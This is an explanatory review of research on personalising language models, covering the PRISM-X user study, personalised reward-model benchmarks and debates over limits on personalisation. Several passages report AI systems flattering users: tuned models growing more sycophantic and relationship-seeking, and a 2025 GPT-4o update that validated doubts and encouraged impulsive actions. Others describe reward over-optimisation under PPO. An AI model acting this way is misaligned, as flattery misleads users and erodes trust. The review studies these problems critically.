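The first term is the usual loss on the recorded choices. The second pushes the combined model's predicted probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher. If the teacher gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, this term trains the combined model towards 80% rather than 100%. The researchers need to know each user's group only during training. Afterwards, the model uses the user's embedding and a few past choices.

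In one test, a user who prefers a literary style asks for three things needed for a successful job hunt. One answer is a rhyming poem and the other is a conventional numbered list. The user-embedding model scored the poem 3.77 lower than the list, which implies a 2% chance that the user would choose it. PAFO scored the poem 0.66 higher, which implies a 66% chance.

PAFO clearly improves on pooling, but it is less certain that it beats simpler remedies. The PersonalLLM minority is 15 users with 20 test pairs each. On those 300 pairs, PAFO made 5 more correct predictions than giving these users extra weight did, a difference that could easily be chance.

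PAFO would also be harder to use with real people, because researchers would first have to find out whose preferences are rare. In the simulation, they can compute how every other user would judge each pair, but few real datasets have enough people judging the same answers. With real people, methods that give extra influence to hard-to-predict users, such as Meta Reward Modeling, could also fit careless choices instead of unusual tastes.

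## PRISM-X: personalised models judged by the people they were trained for

Most tests of personalised models use simulated users or check predictions against choices people have already made. Neither method shows whether people would prefer talking to a model tuned to their own choices. To find out, researchers invited PRISM's participants back for *PRISM-X*, and 530 people from 52 countries returned in September 2025, nearly two years after rating answers for the original dataset.

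### Four models side by side

Each participant talked to four models:

- The generic model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on its own preference data.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after further tuning with DPO on the choices of all PRISM participants.
- The personalised model was the same Llama after tuning on the same choices, with an extra input that differed from person to person.
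- The prompted model was a Llama without further tuning, whose instructions included a description of the participant.

Commercial assistants mostly personalise by prompting, for example by adding a user's saved instructions or memories to the conversation. Descriptions of some participants contained only demographic facts such as age and employment. Others also contained the participant's own 2023 statement of how an AI model should behave, and a profile GPT-4o had written from their past conversations and choices. All four models had instructions to answer in about 50 words.

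Participants talked about four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. Only the last was new. For each subject, they wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each of the four models and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four in parallel for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. Participants saw the models only under labels such as "Model A", which changed with each subject.

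### A personal part and a common part

The personalised model uses P-DPO, the method of Li and colleagues. P-DPO puts extra lists of numbers, called soft tokens, in front of those that represent the prompt. They don't correspond to any words, and training adjusts their numbers directly. In *PRISM-X*, each user $u$ has ten soft tokens, written together as $e_u$, which are a weighted mixture of ten shared sets $V_1$ to $V_{10}$:

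$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{u,k}\, V_k.$$

Each person therefore has only ten numbers of their own, the weights $w_{u,k}$. As in LoRe, everything else is learned from everyone's choices.

P-DPO makes an answer's DPO score depend on the user:

$$s_\theta(x,y,u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The loss for a preference pair then has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c,u) - s_\theta(x,y_r,u)\big) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c,u_0) - s_\theta(x,y_r,u_0)\big).$$

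The $u$ term is the usual DPO loss, computed with the soft tokens of the person who made the choice. The $u_0$ term is the loss for the same pair, computed with a generic set of soft tokens. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the two terms count equally.

Suppose one user likes blunt answers and most people prefer gentle ones. The generic tokens learn from everyone's pairs, so they steer the model towards gentle answers. The user's own weights learn only from that user's pairs, so they can steer the model towards blunt answers for that user alone. A new user, who has no weights yet, gets the generic tokens.

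Half of this loss is almost the same as the pooled model's, and training made only one pass through the data. The two tuned models were therefore likely to behave similarly unless people's choices differed strongly.

### Tuning helped more than personalising

The table shows how often each model gave the favourite first answer, and how its ratings and prices compared with the generic model's.

| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating | Rating at equal length | Weekly price |
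|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models beat the generic one. In a statistical model fitted to the final rankings, the personalised model has a 59% chance of placing above the generic model, and the pooled model has a 58% chance. But the personalised model has only a 51% chance of placing above the pooled one, with a margin of error of two points. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from tuning on the choices of a varied group of people rather than from adapting to the individual.

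The personalised model's lead of 1.46 rating points over the pooled model is statistically significant, but it depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. In about 7% of conversations, a model failed to answer at some point, and the pooled model failed most often. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The main analysis estimates this penalty and adjusts for it. The lead shrank to 0.9 points when the researchers instead dropped the affected conversations, to 0.7 when they dropped every comparison that included a failure, and to 0.4 when they dropped the affected participants. The standard error in the main analysis is 0.7, so leads this small could easily be due to chance.

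The lead in first choices is more robust, staying about the same when the researchers drop the affected comparisons or participants. However, it narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054).

Even this lead may not come from personalisation, because the personalised model also had soft tokens and a two-part loss that the pooled model lacked. Giving some participants another person's soft tokens would have shown whether matching the tokens to the person mattered, but the experiment did not do this.

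Participants also rated how likely each model was to know their preferences. The prompted model, the only one given a written description of the participant, was rated lowest. Among the models' first answers, the one participants picked as most personalised was also their favourite 79% of the time. People evidently can't tell very well whether a model is using information about them, and tend to call an answer personalised if they like it.

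The poor result for prompting applies to small open models with simple prompts, and the researchers expect leading commercial models to do better. However, participants rated the prompted 70-billion-parameter model six points lower than the 8-billion-parameter one.

### The effect of longer answers

First answers averaged 355 characters for the tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. PRISM's participants had favoured longer answers, and the tuned models learned to write them. Each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds over the generic model's by about 25%. The actual increase was 46% for the personalised model and 31% for the pooled one.

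When the researchers adjusted for answer length in the first choices, the personalised model still had 14% higher odds of being chosen than the generic one, but the pooled model's advantage fell to 2%, which could be chance. After the full conversations, also adjusted for length, both tuned models had 19% higher odds of ranking first than the generic model. Length explains much of the benefit of tuning, but it can't explain the personalised model's small lead over the pooled one in first choices, because their first answers were about equally long.

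The length correction is less reliable for whole conversations, because people write more to a model they like and so get more text back. It also treats length as a bias, although some participants may have had good reasons to want more than 50 words.

### How a pooled model can suit individuals

One explanation for the small gap is that the prompt already reveals something about the person. PRISM's participants wrote their own messages and judged the answers to them. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, pooled training therefore learns from choices with the average probability

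$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\, \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $P(u \mid x)$ is the probability that user $u$ is the one who wrote $x$. People who are likely to ask a question have the most influence on how the model answers it.

Suppose half of all users want answers that draw on faith, but 90% of those who ask about prayer do. A pooled model can learn to give faith-based answers to questions about prayer without knowing who is asking. On those questions, a personal embedding would help only the other 10% of askers. The researchers suggest that returning participants may have raised the same topics in the same style as two years earlier, in which case the pooled model would already have suited them.

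This only works if people with different preferences write different prompts. A pooled model can't distinguish a religious user from a non-religious one if both ask in the same words whether God exists. The tuned models' advantage was about as large for conversations on emotional wellbeing, which PRISM hadn't covered. This suggests they had also learned things most people like on any subject, such as longer answers.

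The gap may also be small because PRISM has too little data on each person, or because its participants mostly wanted the same things. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need many choices per person and several people judging answers to the same prompts.

### Stable statements and less stable choices

A model trained on someone's choices from 2023 can suit them in 2025 only if their preferences have lasted. By 2025, 32% of participants used language models every day, up from 5% in 2023. Yet when shown their 2023 statements of how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Almost half edited the text when invited to, but usually only slightly. The only theme that became significantly more common was the wish for help tailored to the user, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

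This is weak evidence that people would still choose the same answers. People can easily keep endorsing a wish for honesty and politeness, and in the original PRISM data, general preferences poorly predicted what people valued in a particular conversation. Participants in *PRISM-X* didn't re-judge any of their old pairs of answers.

The experiment shows how consistent participants were within a few minutes, because they both ranked and rated the same four conversations. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two lists averaged 0.57. This is the share of pairs of models in the same order in both lists minus the share in the opposite order, so about 79% of pairs kept their order if there were no ties. Some of the reversals probably involve models that a participant liked almost equally.

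Participants' behaviour was a poor guide to their stated preferences. The model they wrote to first or most often matched their stated favourite only about 30 to 39% of the time. A company that learns preferences from usage could therefore end up with a different reward than a company that asks users what they prefer.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated users, giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and 2023 statement. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The table compares GPT-4o's rankings with the participants' rankings and includes the participants' ratings as a benchmark.

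| Source of the prediction | Found the participant's favourite | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 69% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, from the participant's conversations | 40% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, from its own conversations | 32% | 0.11 |
| Chance | 25% | 0 |

Overall, each of the four models was about as popular with simulated users as with real ones (correlations of 0.98 and 0.99). A high correlation is easier to reach when there are only four models and two are clearly better than the others. When GPT-4o ranked the models from the participants' conversations, it also put the pooled model ahead of the personalised one.

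Aggregate results can be accurate even when individual predictions are poor, because mistakes about different people partly cancel out. Participants ranked the personalised model first about 31% of the time, so always guessing that model would have been almost as accurate as letting GPT-4o hold its own conversations. Holding its own conversations made the test hard, since a real person might also choose differently after a different conversation. But even when GPT-4o was given the participants' own conversations, it predicted their choices far less accurately than their ratings did.

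One reason is that the order of the models strongly influenced GPT-4o's rankings. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. People ranked the model in each of the four screen positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. The researchers had randomised the order, so this bias didn't distort the overall comparison, but the bias still added errors to individual predictions.

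Simulated users were also more polished in conversation than real participants, agreed more readily, and tended to raise general policy topics such as remote work and universal basic income. Some subjects came up only with real participants, including abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news. The simulations used an older model with a short description of each person, and newer simulators may do better. The results still cast doubt on tests of personalisation that use AI judges in place of the users, as in the evaluation of P-GenRM's answers.

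### More agreeable and more personal

To see what tuning changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several qualities. Sycophancy meant agreeing excessively, flattering the user and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. The tuned models scored higher on both and gave more specific answers.

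For each quality, the table shows the effect of tuning and the quality's association with participants' ratings, holding length and the other qualities constant. The last column is the product of the two.

| Quality | Increase from tuning | Rating points per point of the quality | Approximate contribution to the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
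| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

By this rough estimate, greater specificity contributed slightly more than sycophancy and relationship-seeking combined. These are associations, so something else about the answers may have caused the higher ratings. The increases are also small. Even the personalised model, which scored highest on both traits, averaged only 3.1 out of 10 for sycophancy and 3.6 for relationship-seeking. Because the analysis combines the two tuned models, it doesn't show how much personalising added.

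Sycophancy also increased slightly during real conversations. After a more sycophantic answer, the user's next message tended to be more sycophantic, and so did the model's reply to it. When a simulated user sent a more sycophantic message, the model became less sycophantic. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss the increase.

The ratings show what people liked after a few minutes. The experiment was too short to test whether participants would make worse decisions or become more dependent on a model after months of use, though the researchers cite other studies that link sycophantic and relationship-seeking AI to such problems.

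### Thumbs-up votes and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

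OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The company combines several reward signals in training, and it believes the changes in this update together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

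$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{main}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{votes}}(x,y),$$

and a user asks about a reckless business plan. An honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward, and 2 points lower on the votes. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the honest answer has the higher total by 0.4 points. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2, although neither score has changed.

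Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly" off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision. Sycophancy can make users like a model more, so a trial that measures whether they like it is unlikely to catch the problem.

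OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that removes only the votes. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The company was using feedback from many users to improve one model for everyone, so this kind of failure can happen without a personal reward. Fitting a reward to each user's votes could increase flattery for people who reward it and reduce it for people who vote against it. The people most easily misled by flattery might get the most of it.

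OpenAI nevertheless included more personalisation in its remedy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, it argued that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of personalities and more direct control. Choosing a personality from a menu differs from having a model infer one from votes, because the user knows what they asked for. Participants in *PRISM-X* made a similar distinction. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, they rated personalisation based on their instructions or ratings at 74 on average, and methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or facial expressions at 53.

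### Whether to personalise, and within what limits

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. Someone in the minority on directness, formality and level of detail gets an answer that is unsuitable on all three. If each preference split 60–40 independently of the others, only 22% of people would be in the majority on all three.

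One objection to personalising models is that most people seem satisfied with current ones. Gârbacea replies that they have never had a personalised model to compare. Participants in *PRISM-X* could compare the two, and on average they hardly preferred the personalised model to the pooled one. The experiment supports tuning a small model on the choices of a broad population, but it provides little evidence that adapting to individuals is much better than pooling.

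It doesn't refute that claim either. The median PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, and the researchers tested one personalised method on one 8-billion-parameter model. The 50-word limit also left little room for people to differ over detail, which is one of the main examples in the argument for personalisation. An average can also hide large benefits for a few people. The gap would also be about 1.5 points if one participant in ten gained 15 points and the others gained nothing.

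Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark that compares a model's output with existing records, such as headlines an author has written. Imitating a person's past writing is a different task from giving answers the person prefers, so these gains don't contradict the results of the human experiment.

Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea answers that this calls for better models of preferences, because some preferences, such as those about communication style, are fairly stable and others depend on the situation. That is reasonable when a model can observe the situation, for example that the user is in a hurry, but it doesn't help when people contradict themselves for no discernible reason.

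Before personalised models were common, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) examined their risks in *Personalisation within bounds*. They criticise pooled training as a "tyranny of the crowdworker" because it often adapts models to the tastes of fewer than 100 people, which they call implicit personalisation. But they warn that explicit personalisation, which adapts a model to each user, could combine the known risks of language models with those of personalised news feeds.

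Many of the risks they list come with a benefit. A more useful model may encourage over-reliance, and a more empathetic one may lead people to treat it as human. Users also have to supply feedback, which amounts to unpaid work. The model may reinforce a user's biases or stereotype them, and if this happens to many people, society could become more polarised.

Gârbacea accepts many of these risks but argues that refusing to personalise also has drawbacks, and that pooled models manipulate people too, by making their views more alike. This stretches the meaning of manipulation. A shared model also has the practical advantage that outsiders can test it to find out what everyone is getting. OpenAI recognised that GPT-4o had become sycophantic within days, probably in part because so many users had received the same update. Sycophancy would be harder to notice in a personalised model that showed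 it to only some of its users.

Both papers therefore want limits on personalisation. Kirk and colleagues focus on who should set them. They propose three tiers: governments or international bodies set restrictions that nobody can change, companies add their own, and users personalise the model within those bounds. Gârbacea focuses on which behaviour may vary:

| Treatment | Behaviour |
|---|---|
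| Free to personalise | Style, tone, length, format, technical level |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, emotionally charged situations, vulnerable users |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, harm to others |

The reasoning, as with a common limit on harm, is that false or dangerous content can affect people other than the user. The rule works less well for sycophancy, which can begin with tone. A warmer style may be harmless when someone asks for a recipe, but it could make a reckless plan sound sensible even if every fact is correct. Developers would therefore have to check how a personalised tone affects the substance of the advice, as well as restrict certain topics.

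Gârbacea also wants users to be able to read, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. The models in *PRISM-X* show that this can be hard to combine with good performance. A user could easily read and correct the prompted model's description, but that model did worst. The personalised model did best, but it stored ten weights for each person, which a user could delete but not meaningfully read.

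## Testing reward models against individual users' preferences

*PRISM-X* needed 530 people to talk to four models. Developers usually compare reward models with less effort by using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and answers with the better answers already marked. Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model gives the better answer the highest score. A benchmark can measure personalisation only if the better answer depends on the user.

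### One correct answer for everyone

*RewardBench 2*, a widely used general benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), doesn't test reward models against individual users' preferences. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories. The last column shows the scores of the best model at publication, an 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million filtered preference pairs.

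| Category | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error | 85% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66% |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the wrong result | 78% |
| Safety | 450 | It complies when it should refuse | 97% |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | 98% |
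| Ties | 102 | It isn't one of several correct answers | 81% |

Except in the Ties category, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores, which was 84.1% for this model. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the same figure a year later, and *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 87.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same series. The higher score may not be an improvement, because weighting every prompt equally, rather than every category, would raise the 84.1% to about 89%.

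Malik and colleagues chose objective errors because they considered human preferences too subjective to use as a target. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also means information about the user can't improve the score. An answer with a wrong date is wrong for everyone, so a reward model that ignores the user can score 100%.

The Ties category penalises strong preferences among correct answers. When the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model gets full marks only if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct colours. But a wide spread might be right for a user who always wants green. Lambert, who helped create the benchmark, acknowledges in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that what counts as a good response depends heavily on the user's context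 and goals.

The benchmark's scores predict some practical results. Across 113 reward models, they had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers. They correlated much less with results from reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tuned a language model with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. Reward models that scored from 50% to 68% gave similar results if they suited the training setup, but some higher-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different line of language models than the one being trained.

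### Real choices, filtered for disagreement

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from the choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. They kept users with at least five preference pairs, had GPT-4o-mini select prompts that seemed to leave room for personalisation, and kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. After filtering, the median user had 7 pairs on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM.

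The table shows how well reward models with 8 billion parameters predicted the choices. The persona is SynthesizeMe's written description of the user.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 68% | 64% |
| Pooled, plus a persona | 67% | 63% |
| Pooled, plus a persona and past choices | 70% | 63% |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | 57% | 56% |
| Variational preference learning | 55% | 58% |
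| PAL | 57% | 54% |

Adding a persona made no clear difference, given margins of error of four to six points on Chatbot Arena and one to two on PRISM. The pooled model easily beat the three older personalised methods, but it also had more training data, because it learned from the unfiltered datasets while the older methods needed users with a history of choices.

The pooled model's accuracy also shows that personal taste is hard to isolate by filtering. AI judges may disagree just because two answers are about equally good. Most pairs had only one human judge, so the data doesn't show whether another user would have chosen differently.

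### Answers written to miss a user's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers that were supposed to differ only in how well they suited one user. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with the user's earlier questions and a list of about five things the user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, a chosen one meant to meet the user's criteria and a rejected one meant to avoid them.

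The resulting dataset has 2,830 pairs of answers, one pair per user, covering arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Five annotators rated every answer, and Gemini rewrote the unsatisfactory ones. No user chose between the two answers, so the labels show which answer meets the listed criteria, not which one the user would have picked.

| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
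|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 76% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion parameters | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 67% | 72% |
| Skywork-V2, 1 billion parameters | 62% | 71% | 68% |
| Pooled model trained on Chatbot Arena | 59% | 58% | 61% |
| GPO | 59% | 67% | 68% |
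| Variational preference learning | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| PAL | 49% | 49% | 51% |

The paper's headline figure of 75.94% is Gemini's score on lifestyle questions. Its average across the three subjects is about 75%.

Larger models weren't consistently more accurate. Among the InternLM2 models, average accuracy rose from 54% at 1.8 billion parameters to 71% at 7 billion, then fell to 66% at 20 billion. The R3 models improved steadily with size, from 66% at 4 billion to 70% at 14 billion.

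The personalised methods did worse than most generic models, but this is weak evidence against them because the main comparison withheld the user's history from every model. The personalised methods also normally learn from a user's past choices, and this benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to modify them, for example by having PAL predict a user's weights from text.

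### Using the user's history

General reward models did worse when Ma and colleagues added the user's ten most relevant earlier questions to the prompt. These models have learned to score an answer to a request, but not to infer from earlier questions what the user wants now.

The researchers then trained a planner, a language model that makes this inference first. Given the question $x$ and the user's history $h$, it writes a list of likely criteria $\hat{k}$, which the reward model uses to score each answer $y$:

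$$\hat{k} = \text{planner}(x,h), \qquad \text{score} = r(x,\hat{k},y).$$

This usually restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without any history. When given the user's true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98 to 99% of the time, so working out the criteria seems harder than applying them. But Gemini had also written the answers to meet or miss these criteria, so the true list comes close to revealing which answer is correct.

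Training on user descriptions gave mixed results. With 8-billion-parameter models, adding a profile helped in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject. PAL gained the most on average, followed by variational preference learning, which reached 71% on lifestyle questions but didn't improve on society questions. However, the 3-billion-parameter pooled model averaged 70% without a profile, higher than any personalised method averaged with a profile at either size.

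### Quality differences between the answers

Ma and colleagues say the two answers in a pair differ only in how well they meet the user's criteria. Their own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, show smaller differences in general quality too:

| Quality | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
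| User's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

A reward model may not need any personalisation to score 75% in the arts category, where the average gap in helpfulness is half a point. If half of the pairs differ by one point and the rest are tied, a model that always picked the more helpful answer and chose at random on ties would be right 75% of the time without any information about the user. The real ratings may be distributed differently, and annotators may have rated an answer less helpful because it missed the user's criteria.

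Some of the criteria also describe things that most people would want. For example, a question about a problem at work came with the criterion "Communication with Supervisor". The chosen answer recommends a structured conversation, while the rejected one covers only technical matters. Ma and colleagues accept that this overlap explains why generic models beat chance. They attribute the remaining gap to personal preferences, but some of it could equally come from models failing to recognise the generally better answer.

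Style also partly predicts which answer was chosen. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the chosen answer 61 to 65% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, although several of the reward models did no better than the classifier. Their stronger evidence is that the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than about two points when another model paraphrased all the answers.

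Gemini 3 Flash had written both answers in every pair, so a general preference for its own text wouldn't explain its lead. But it might be better than other models at distinguishing an answer it wrote normally from one in which it deliberately left things out. Testing it on pairs written by a different model would show whether it keeps its lead.

### From benchmark scores to better answers

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score well on the benchmark lead to answers that meet users' criteria. They used six generic reward models with a small language model, first to pick the best of 16 answers and then to train the language model with PPO. An AI judge that had the users' true criteria rated the results.

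| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank with best-of-16 | Rank with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2, 8 billion | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2, 1 billion | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2, 3 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The new benchmark's rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. PersonalRewardBench did worse, at 0.09 for best-of-16 and 0.03 to 0.14 for PPO. But with only six models, a random order would do at least as well as the new benchmark about one time in three for best-of-16 and one time in four for PPO. The researchers point out that each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs. That makes the benchmark scores precise, but the correlation still rests on six models.

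They also report a much higher score, 0.92 to 0.93, on normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure that gives most of the weight to the top of the list. With six models, putting the best one first is enough to earn two thirds of the maximum score. The score is therefore high mainly because the same model came first each time, and the benchmark loses little for ranking the second-best model last.

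In the PPO experiments, Ma and colleagues also set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, which makes over-optimisation more likely. Answers to arts questions scored 0.123 before any tuning and 0.007 after tuning with the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. The PPO ranking may therefore reflect how hard each reward model is to exploit more than how well it suits individual users.

Other tests compare reward models with something people wrote or rated. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) had four generic reward models choose among up to 64 candidate texts, then measured how much the chosen text's wording overlapped with a reference text. A personalised ranking model scored higher than all four on each of nine datasets. Like LaMP, this test measures similarity to existing text rather than what a user prefers, but it doesn't depend on an AI judge.

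In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), newly trained reward models correlated with human ratings of personalised answers at only about 0.3, similar to the strongest AI judges. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The paper argues that, ideally, the user who receives an answer should judge it.

### Individual rankings of language models

Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard pools preferences too, but it ranks language models instead of individual answers. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) compared the overall ranking of 20 models with separate rankings for each of the 115 users (out of 13,383) who had cast at least 25 votes. They calculated each ranking with two methods, Bradley–Terry and Elo. Bradley–Terry finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once, while Elo starts every model at the same score and adjusts the scores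 after each vote.

The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. With Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users.

Low correlations can also arise when everyone has the same tastes. These users averaged 59 queries each, with one vote per query and two models per vote, so a typical model appears in about six of a user's votes. Even if that model's true win rate were 50% for every user, its observed win rate for one user would typically be off by about 20 percentage points, enough to put models in the wrong order.

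If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of $s$, the expected correlation between one user's results and the true order is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}.$$

For 20 models with true win rates spaced evenly from 30% to 70%, this gives a correlation of about 0.5 for someone with 59 votes and 0.4 for someone with 25. The Elo average of 0.43 is in that range, so chance alone could explain it. If the true win rates are further apart, shared tastes would produce a higher correlation, and part of the shortfall would reflect real differences between users.

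The small number of votes doesn't explain as easily why Bradley–Terry gave 0.04 and Elo gave 0.43 on the same data. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths individual rankings towards the overall ranking. But a user's Elo scores start out equal and change only with that user's votes, so smoothing would pull them towards a tie, not towards the overall ranking.

A more likely explanation is that the Bradley–Terry calculation becomes unstable with so little data. A model that wins or loses all its votes has no finite best-fitting score, and with three votes at even odds, this happens a quarter of the time. If a user's votes never compare a model in one group with a model in another, the data also can't determine how the groups compare. The resulting order can then depend on software settings.

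As precautions, the researchers required at least 25 votes and left out models that a user had never judged. They also resampled the results to put a margin of error on the average correlation (−0.01 to 0.10 for Bradley–Terry). This shows how precise the average is, but not how much of the disagreement comes from chance. They don't report a simulation in which all users share the same tastes, or a comparison of two rankings from separate halves of each user's votes.

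The second check would be easy. If the two half-rankings correlated at 0.2, the reliability of the full ranking would be $2(0.2)/(1+0.2)$, or 0.33, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Dividing the Elo correlation of 0.43 by the square root of 0.33 would then give an underlying correlation of about 0.75, which would mean that most users broadly agree with the leaderboard.

Gârbacea and colleagues offer some evidence that users' rankings differ systematically. Predicting each user's rankings from the topics and writing style of their queries gave an error 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than predicting the average ranking for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 users and chose the network designs that did best on those same users, so the improvement is probably overstated. The differences might also come from what people ask about, since programmers may favour a model that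 is good at code without having unusual tastes.

### Estimating differences in taste from all votes together

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, use 128,317 votes from the same website, now called Arena, to estimate how widely tastes vary in the whole population, rather than ranking models from a handful of votes per person. Their statistical model predicts each choice from each answer's accuracy (as judged by an AI), its style, and the language model that wrote it, with weights that can vary between users. The average user picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users prefer the answer without the table.

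The researchers then simulated users with these tastes and compared ten language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but a different model was best for 53% of users. Giving each user the model that suited them best won only 55% of comparisons with Gemini, so choosing the wrong model often makes little difference. A system that used information about the user to pick from all ten models' answers to each prompt won 65%, compared with 54% for one that picked from the same answers without that information. The system with user information chose models with a lower average score on general benchmarks, 63 compared with 70 for Gemini.

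These figures apply only when the user's tastes are already known. When the system had to learn them from 40 simulated choices and then pick one model for the user, it won 53% of comparisons.

Fradkin and colleagues don't link votes by the same person, so they can't tell differences between people from inconsistency in one person's votes. If some of the estimated variation is inconsistency, the simulated users have more stable preferences than real users, and personalisation would help less in practice.
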